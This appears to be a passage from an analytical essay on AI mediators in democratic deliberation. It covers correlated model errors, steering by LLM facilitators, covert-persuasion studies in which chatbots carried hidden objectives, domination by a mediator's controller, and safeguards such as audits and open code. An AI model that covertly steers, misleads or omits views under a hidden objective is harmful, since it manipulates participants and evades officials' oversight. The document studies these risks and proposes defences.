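Relying on the same model is dangerous when the bodies that are supposed to check the same decision all depend on it. Using the same tool in many places does not by itself amount to tight coupling. For example, Consult has processed a British consultation on disability benefits and a Scottish one on cosmetic procedures. An error in one would not remove a check on the other, because they concern different decisions.

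Researchers could test for this fairly cheaply by running a set of real comments, including a few known rare concerns, through the tools used by a ministry, a parliamentary committee and a newspaper. They would count how often all three tools miss the same concern, and compare that with how often three human readers working separately all miss the same one. This would measure shared error in the task that matters, so researchers would not have to infer it from exam questions.

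### Using several models

Using different models can help a lot even when their errors are correlated. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every firm used the same ranking, 75% of applicants would get no interviews. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If the rankings had been independent, only 0.3% would have got none (0.75^20).

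Interviews are a better comparison for forums than jobs, because one concern can appear in many reports, just as one applicant can get many interviews. The 20% probably includes some people who were unsuitable for this job by any standard, so it probably overstates the harm from shared errors. Even so, choosing different models prevented most of the exclusion that a single ranking would cause.

Models from different suppliers can still make the same errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to choose models. They measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together, since texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed as one. They then compared the shared errors of 703 pairs of models on separate test questions. The most different pairs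 had about half the excess shared error of the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167, where 0 means no more shared error than expected by chance).

In the same tests, differences in meaning between models' answers were a poor guide to how many errors the models shared. Excess shared error was 0.141 for the pairs whose answers were closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart. A ministry that chose two models because their summaries seemed to make different points might gain little. Tieman and Markou's method is more promising, but even the best pairs shared more errors than chance would predict. In HABERMOLT, agents that users ran outside the platform presumably relied on more varied models, yet their opinions were as similar to each other (0.747) as those the platform's own agents wrote from notes.

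A second model can also check the first one's work, but it may approve mistakes it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models for this reason. This makes agreement between two models weaker evidence that they are right. But models sometimes disagree sharply. Low and colleagues had two models judge whether a more specific group statement represented users better than a standard one. GPT-5.4 mini preferred the specific version in 26% of its clear verdicts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 87%. Staff who see a disagreement like that have good reason to read the opinions themselves.

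Several models could also be combined to produce one shared result, which Hedden and Raghavan call an ensemble. In their hiring simulations, averaging all the firms' independent estimates and giving every firm the average worked best. Having each firm use its own estimate worked almost as well, and having every firm use a single ordinary algorithm worked worst. They doubt whether ensembles are always practical. The simulated estimates also had independent errors, while language models' errors are not independent.

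Averaging the models' results could also hide a rare concern. If only one model out of five lists the minibuses, a summary of the themes that most models found will leave them out. For consultations, it would be safer to show officials anything that at least one model found. This would produce more false alarms, but officials can dismiss those quickly, while they can't consider a concern that was left out.

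### Keeping some forums free of AI

If language models have similar biases, some checks should not depend on any of them. Hedden and Raghavan note that a shared algorithm can still lead people to good options if some people don't strictly follow its recommendations. By analogy, a government might only need to run a few forums without AI to give neglected arguments a second look, if other forums learn from those few.

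People share errors too, because they have common cultures and sources of information. Spiro found that human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT resembled the models' biases across five subject areas, which suggests models learned them from human writing. Five subjects are too few to be confident about this. Still, a forum without AI might overlook some of the same things as a forum with it.

Members of an AI-free forum also arrive with opinions they formed elsewhere, so keeping AI out of the forum does not undo the effect of what they read beforehand. In the worked example from Tsirtsis and colleagues' model, if AI edits only half of what everybody reads, the final shift falls from about 0.038 to 0.021, but it affects everyone equally, including people who never use AI themselves.

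An AI-free forum can still prevent a model from choosing what its members hear or writing their conclusions. The assembly on heavy vehicles could have people take the notes and read a random sample of the original comments. If members wanted to see the ministry's AI summary, they could list their own concerns first. Otherwise they may accept the software's suggestions, as Consult's reviewers may have done when they started from its themes.

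Reading by hand is slow, so governments would have to choose where to do it. The best place is probably a body that studies the same question as the AI-assisted forums and can get them to change their conclusions. If the assembly finds the minibuses but the ministry never reads its report, the ministry's chance of missing them is still one in 10.

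## When a mediator steers or dominates a forum

A mediator can push a forum in one direction even if no other forum uses the same model. It steers a group when it changes what the group decides, whether or not anyone intends it to, as a clumsy summary may do. Domination is unchecked power over a forum, which a software company may hold over a thousand meetings without ever using it to steer them. Experiments can measure steering, but finding domination requires asking who controls the mediator and who could stop them.

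### Three people, three charities and a facilitator

The most direct evidence of steering comes from groups that divided real money. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three decided how to split $7,200 among nine charities over three rounds, with three charities in each. Members first divided the round's budget alone, then discussed it by text for five minutes, and then each set a final division. Groups that ended closer to agreement had more weight in the actual payout. The data cover 879 completed sessions by 846 people, a few of whom took part twice.

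The first study, with 204 participants, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. All three had the same short instruction to help the group move towards an exact split. The second study, with 675 participants in 225 groups, used only Gemini and compared two facilitation strategies with having no facilitator. One facilitator summarised the discussion. The other intervened when it detected one of six common problems, such as a silent member or quick agreement without reasons. The researchers instructed both to stay neutral and introduce no ideas of their own.

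Neither strategy produced significantly more agreement. On a 0–100 scale, agreement rose by an average of 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the problem-spotter. There was little room for improvement because at least half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in complete agreement. The study also had slightly fewer than the 264 groups it needed, by the researchers' own formula, for an 80% chance of detecting the small effect they were looking for.

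The facilitators seemed to change where the money went. Participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotter than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summariser. The larger shift is about a sixth of the 33% each charity would get in an equal split. The dollar amount was small, roughly $65, because each charity competed for a third of the budget, about $2,100 in the second study, and the shift averaged 3.1 points over the three conditions.

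Parisi and colleagues suggest, based on the transcripts, that the facilitators shifted the results by repeating participants' proposals. One person's unusual split could become the figure everyone else argued about. In the village, a haulier might ask about allowing ten lorries a day. If the facilitator's next message opens with "ten lorries a day has been suggested", the parents may bargain down from ten when they had meant to start from none. A facilitator can do this while following an instruction to add no ideas of its own.

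This evidence is exploratory because the researchers had not planned to analyse individual charities or chosen the sample size for it. There were 18 comparisons, across nine charities and two facilitators, so some could look significant by chance. The reported result for the Global Fund for Women would survive a standard correction for this (p < 0.001, and 18 × 0.001 = 0.018). But each comparison rests on only about 75 groups per condition, and the three people in each group are not independent because they have just talked to each other. If the test treated them as independent, the result is less certain than reported. The test also compared final divisions, so chance differences in what people wanted beforehand may explain part of the gap.

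In the first study, Gemini seemed to push money towards an animal welfare charity. That result is weaker because the first study had no groups without a facilitator, so the comparison apparently used those from the second study.

### Feeling included

Participants in the second study clearly preferred having a facilitator, and many said this was because it had made sure everyone was heard. That was the second most common reason for preferring either facilitator, after the summariser's recaps and the problem-spotter's good questions.

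The measurements don't show greater inclusion. People sent slightly fewer messages with a facilitator, 14 per discussion compared with 15 without one. Inequality between members, measured as the variance in how many messages each sent, was 2.2 without a facilitator, 2.4 with the summariser and 2.1 with the problem-spotter. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", but the illusion may be narrower than the name suggests. Participants' ratings of whether they felt heard did not rise either, averaging 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with one. The sense of inclusion appears only in the written explanations, which came from people who already preferred that facilitator.

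A message count is also a crude measure of inclusion, because it misses what a quiet member gains when the facilitator brings their only message back up for discussion. Still, an organiser who relied on satisfaction surveys would not have learned that money was moving away from one charity.

The experiments had no human facilitators, so they can't show whether a person would have shifted the money just as much. The discussions also lasted only five minutes. In a longer discussion, members might have time to question the figure that the facilitator kept repeating, or the figure might become more firmly fixed.

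Facilitation can improve decisions in other tasks. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hiring problem with one correct answer. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, and the group could find the best candidate only by pooling them. A language model that wasn't given the answer summarised the chat, prompted quiet members to contribute and argued against early favourites. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of groups with the model and 32.6% of groups without it. Some of the gain may reflect greater unanimity, since a group counted as correct only if nobody dissented.

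Few people would object to that model changing what groups decided, because the groups were right more often. But the charity task had no right answer, and neither do most political questions, so a forum usually can't tell good steering from bad by looking at the result.

### Covert and open persuasion

Somebody could also give a mediator a hidden aim, and the evidence on how well this would work is mixed. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three chatbots. One covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two were unmodified, but users of one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the one open conversation moved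 it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an argument.

Everybody in a forum has come to discuss the topic, so a mediator's covert aim would affect every message, whereas the chatbot had to wait for its user to mention economic policy. The 1-point figure may therefore be too low for a forum, but the 21-point figure may be too high, because participants who talk to each other also hear the other side.

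Covert influence was much stronger in a trial where people had asked for advice. Sabour and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people consult an AI adviser about purchases or personal problems. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote a worse option. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), which describes the version of the study published in September, preferences shifted by up to 38 points for purchases and 20 for personal problems. For purchases, 87% and 79% of participants called the two kinds of misleading adviser helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one.

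The two results are compatible. Someone choosing among unfamiliar fitness trackers may know too little to resist bad advice, while someone with a view on economic policy may have held it for years. If that explains the difference, forums on new and technical subjects are the most vulnerable to steering, and Audrey Tang thought those subjects suited vTaiwan best.

How far a model shifts people's views depends largely on its instructions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models told to argue a side moved people towards that side, while ordinary informative conversations had no measurable effect. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had almost 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model. Models told to promote the theory raised belief in it substantially, and participants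 rated them as more informative than models told to debunk it. Also telling the models to give only accurate information sharply reduced the effect.

An instruction to be accurate would do less to restrain a mediator, because a mediator can mislead by choosing what to include. A recap that gives the parents' best argument and the hauliers' worst one may still be accurate in every sentence.

Participants can also try to manipulate a mediator through what they submit, a risk Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studies in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*.

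### The argument that a mediator dominates

All of this concerns what a mediator does. The argument about domination concerns what its controller could do, and it has four premises:

1. The mediator produces the text that stands for the group's view.
2. Other people rely on that text.
3. Whoever sets the mediator's model, instructions and objective can change the text without anyone noticing.
4. Unchecked power over others is domination even if nobody uses it.

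If all four hold, whoever controls the mediator dominates the forum. If the same mediator serves many forums, its controller dominates much of the deliberative system.

The last premise comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one person dominates another to the extent that the first can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices the other is in a position to make (as explained in *Digital Domination*, Hamilton 2025). A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start tomorrow. The slave will probably also try to please the master in advance. Similarly, if the haulage firm owned the village's mediator, parents might tone down their comments to get them past it, even if the firm never interfered with the software.

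The best reply to the claim that the mediator determines the group's view is that members have the last word. Members of a Habermas Machine group rank the drafts and criticise the winner, and nobody has to endorse a text they dislike. But participants in the charity experiments had even more control, since each set their own final division, and the facilitators still seem to have influenced how the money was divided. Voting lets people reject a bad draft, but they can't choose one they would have preferred if the model never writes it. The reply works better for Polis, which keeps participants' own wording and leaves the program to decide mainly what people see and how the statements rank.

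**Often nobody relies on the result.** Ministries could ignore vTaiwan, and a summary that officials ignore gives its author no power over the law. This limits domination at present, but it is a poor safeguard because reformers want officials to take these results seriously, for instance by making them justify any rejection. Each successful reform of that kind would make the mediator's text more important and therefore more valuable to control, so reducing decoupling can increase the risk of domination. Officials also already rely heavily on the mediator's text when they have 10,000 comments and no time to read them.

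A person in a group of five can see that her objection has disappeared from the statement, but smaller changes are harder to catch. No single group in the charity experiments could have detected the 5.5-point shift, which emerged only from averages over dozens of groups with and without a facilitator. A council that holds one forum has nothing to compare it with. A summary for officials is even easier to alter, because a mediator can leave something out and the people who wrote the comments may never see the summary. This doesn't require changing any participant's mind, so the finding that covert persuasion barely works offers no reassurance about summaries.

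Hamilton points to Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer as critics who defend the older idea of freedom as the absence of interference. On that view, a vendor that could alter a summary but never does so leaves everyone's freedom intact. The disagreement over unused power matters less for a closed mediator than for a slave and a master, because outsiders can't tell whether the mediator's owner is using the power. Even someone who cares only about actual interference needs a way to check for it.

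Hamilton notes that Pettit considers interference unjust only if it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices. By that standard, the Global Fund for Women case was steering but not domination, because nobody set out to take money from the fund. It could count as domination if an operator learned of such a tilt and kept it because it suited them.

### Human chairs have this power too

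The most serious objection to this argument is that human chairs and facilitators have long had similar power, so if that power is domination, it predates language models. A chair decides who speaks next, sums up the discussion and often approves the minutes. A facilitator paid by the ministry may know which answer the minister would like.

Software could reduce domination. Hamilton describes an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms have no will of their own, leave officials less discretion and are free of moods and hunger. Sparks and Jayaram attach conditions, including that people can challenge the results and that the program does not simply carry out its creators' will. A model is also easier to test than a human chair, because an auditor can run the same comments through it a hundred times, changing only the name of the company that one comment criticises.

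Although the objection shows that AI mediation doesn't introduce a new kind of power, the amount of power may still differ. A human chair works in one room at a time, in front of participants who can complain or ask for a different one. An AI supplier can, in an afternoon, change the instructions for every forum it serves.

AI may also be more persuasive than a chair. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters, among others, across 18,978 conversations. Much of the advantage came from supplying more information faster. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length.

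An easy precaution might be to limit how much a mediator can write. In the first charity study, GPT-5 mini wrote an average of 579 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote about 100. In the second study, the facilitators had more restrained instructions and wrote between 120 and 186 words. Participants in that study clearly preferred having a facilitator, so brevity need not make one unpopular. But brevity may not prevent steering, because the briefest facilitator was the one associated with the 5.5-point shift.

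### Four tests

Whether a mediator dominates a forum depends on how people use it. Four questions help to judge this: who sets the objective, who can inspect the mediator, who can overrule it, and who can leave. The table applies these questions to Polis in vTaiwan, the Habermas Machine in its experiments, and a hypothetical summariser that a company sells to a ministry while keeping its model and instructions secret.

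| Test | Polis in vTaiwan | Habermas Machine | Closed commercial summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the objective? | Developers set the formulas; volunteers and officials set the question | The researchers, who chose the training, the voting rule and how to produce the questions | The vendor, within the terms of the contract |
| Who can inspect it? | Anyone can read the code and published votes | Anyone can read the questions and data; the models' workings are opaque | The ministry, if the contract allows it |
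| Who can overrule it? | The face-to-face meeting, the ministry and parliament | Group members, by ranking and criticising drafts | Officials who read the original comments |
| Who can leave? | Participants and organisers | Participants | The ministry, if it can switch supplier; commenters only by staying silent |

Polis in vTaiwan does best, though largely because of the process around the software. Its weakest point was the organisers' role, since they supplied part of the consensus on Uber and decided which statements to delete. Outsiders could establish this years later because the records were public.

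Members have a real say over the text the Habermas Machine produces, but no say over its objective. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that the voting rule could be changed to give minorities more weight, and they leave open who should train and deploy such a system. This hardly mattered in the experiments because no decision followed. A council that adopted the machine would have to decide who may change the voting rule.

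The closed summariser does badly on every test. Its summaries might still be excellent, and an honest vendor might never misuse its position. But if a summary left out the parents' minibus problem, they couldn't find out whether the model had omitted it by mistake or somebody had instructed it to play down objections. An official could find the problem in the original comments, but the ministry bought the software to avoid having to read them all.

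The power to overrule a mediator protects people bound by a forum's decision much more than the option to leave. A haulier who leaves a village forum on a lorry ban must still obey any ban that results, but no longer has a say in it. Leaving works better for institutions, because a vendor that could lose a ministry's business has a reason to behave well.

### Few suppliers and no standards

A few large AI laboratories and civic technology firms control the infrastructure for AI-supported deliberation. Weinberg argues that switching is often difficult for a government that has built its consultations on one firm's platform, and that the firm can change its terms or algorithm, or discontinue the product. Weinberg compares this dependence to privatising the machinery of elections, and says it has attracted far less scrutiny from regulators.

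Contracts could limit the vendor's power, but Weinberg thinks they usually don't. He says public bodies with few technical staff write loose specifications, which vendors interpret generously, and that these bodies routinely waive their right to audit the algorithm or exercise it poorly. He gives no figures for how often this happens, so his account is best read as an experienced observer's judgement.

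Buyers also cannot ask for a certified product, because AI tools in deliberation have no established international standard, although international monitoring norms exist for election technology. Weinberg wants bodies such as the OECD to set minimum requirements for transparency, auditing, minority views and control of data. He would also bar a tool from public deliberation unless independent testing showed that it preserved dissenting and rare contributions about as well as people working without AI.

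That test would be hard to run because someone would first have to measure how well people preserve rare contributions, which the British evaluations didn't do.

Concentrated ownership is a separate problem from shared errors. A ministry might use several models to catch more mistakes, but if it buys them all through one company's platform, that company can still change what officials read. If every ministry runs its own copy of the same open model, no vendor controls the summaries, but they may all contain the same mistake.

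### Safeguards and the evidence for them

**A vote on the final text** counters the claim that the mediator decides what the group thinks. Participants in the British experiments had such a vote, and they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But their reports are weak evidence that there was no pressure, given how many people called misleading advisers helpful. The developers' own check for steering was too small to establish whether it occurred.

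Zaghouani would go further and let participants veto the result. Before the discussion, participants' representatives and facilitators would also agree on limits to the mediator's objective, such as how much weight it gives to broad endorsement and to minority views. This is the only one of these proposals that gives participants a say in the mediator's objective. Zaghouani reports no trial of the design.

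**Independent sources** can make others less reliant on the mediator's text. Officials can read a sample of the original comments, follow a summary's links back to them, or hear from a forum that used a different mediator. The best evidence that a second source helps comes from Costello and colleagues, who found that a later correction could reverse the effect of a model that had promoted a conspiracy theory. However, the researchers knew who had been misled and about what, whereas a newspaper would have to discover that a summary was slanted before it could correct it.

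**Open code** makes it harder to change a tool unnoticed, but only if someone inspects the code. Outsiders have been able to recalculate Polis's results and examine its formulas, yet the bug in how it chose statements lasted about 16 months while the code was public.

Open code also reveals less about a language model than about a formula, because readers can see the instructions but not why the model produced one wording rather than another. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* argues that organisers should therefore perhaps prefer simpler algorithms, even if they work less well, unless the legitimacy of the decision matters little. That is a sensible default for ranking statements or grouping votes. The choice is much harder for summarising 10,000 comments, because a simple algorithm may lose too much of what people said.

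**Outside audits** can find problems that reading the code does not reveal. Zaghouani suggests removing a contribution and generating the statement again to see whether the relevant clause changes. This could reveal a clause that doesn't depend on anything participants wrote. Auditors could also follow the charity experiments, which compared the decisions and satisfaction of groups with and without a facilitator and found a shift that satisfaction ratings had missed. That comparison needed hundreds of groups. Most councils could not run a test that large, but a national body could do so before anyone buys the tool.

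An audit should lead to fixes as well as find problems, so someone must be able to make the vendor act on the findings. There is no evidence yet on whether audits would lead to fixes, since none of the deployments covered in earlier sections has a reported case of an outside audit leading to a change in a mediator.

**Public ownership** addresses the worry about vendors more completely than a contract can. Weinberg proposes that governments, foundations and international bodies jointly fund open platforms with democratically accountable management. Britain's Consult shows one benefit of public development, because the government published its evaluation in enough detail for outsiders to see that reviewers had started from the software's answers.

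But public ownership gives the power to steer a forum to the government, which is rarely neutral about its own consultations. A ruling party that controlled both the mediator and the list of witnesses would have more power over a hearing than most vendors would want. A public mediator would be safer if it were run by a body that ministers can't direct, as elections or official statistics are in many countries. No study has compared steering by publicly and privately owned mediators.

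The evidence for all five safeguards comes from mediators that nobody was trying to misuse. A better test would give some mediators a hidden instruction to favour one side, and give different groups different safeguards. One set of groups would vote on the text, another could read the instructions, and an auditor would examine a third. Researchers could then measure how often each safeguard exposed the hidden instruction and how far the decision had moved by then. They would need participants' consent to some deception and would have to explain it fully afterwards. Sabour and colleagues' trial shows that people can miss a hidden objective when they deal with an adviser alone.
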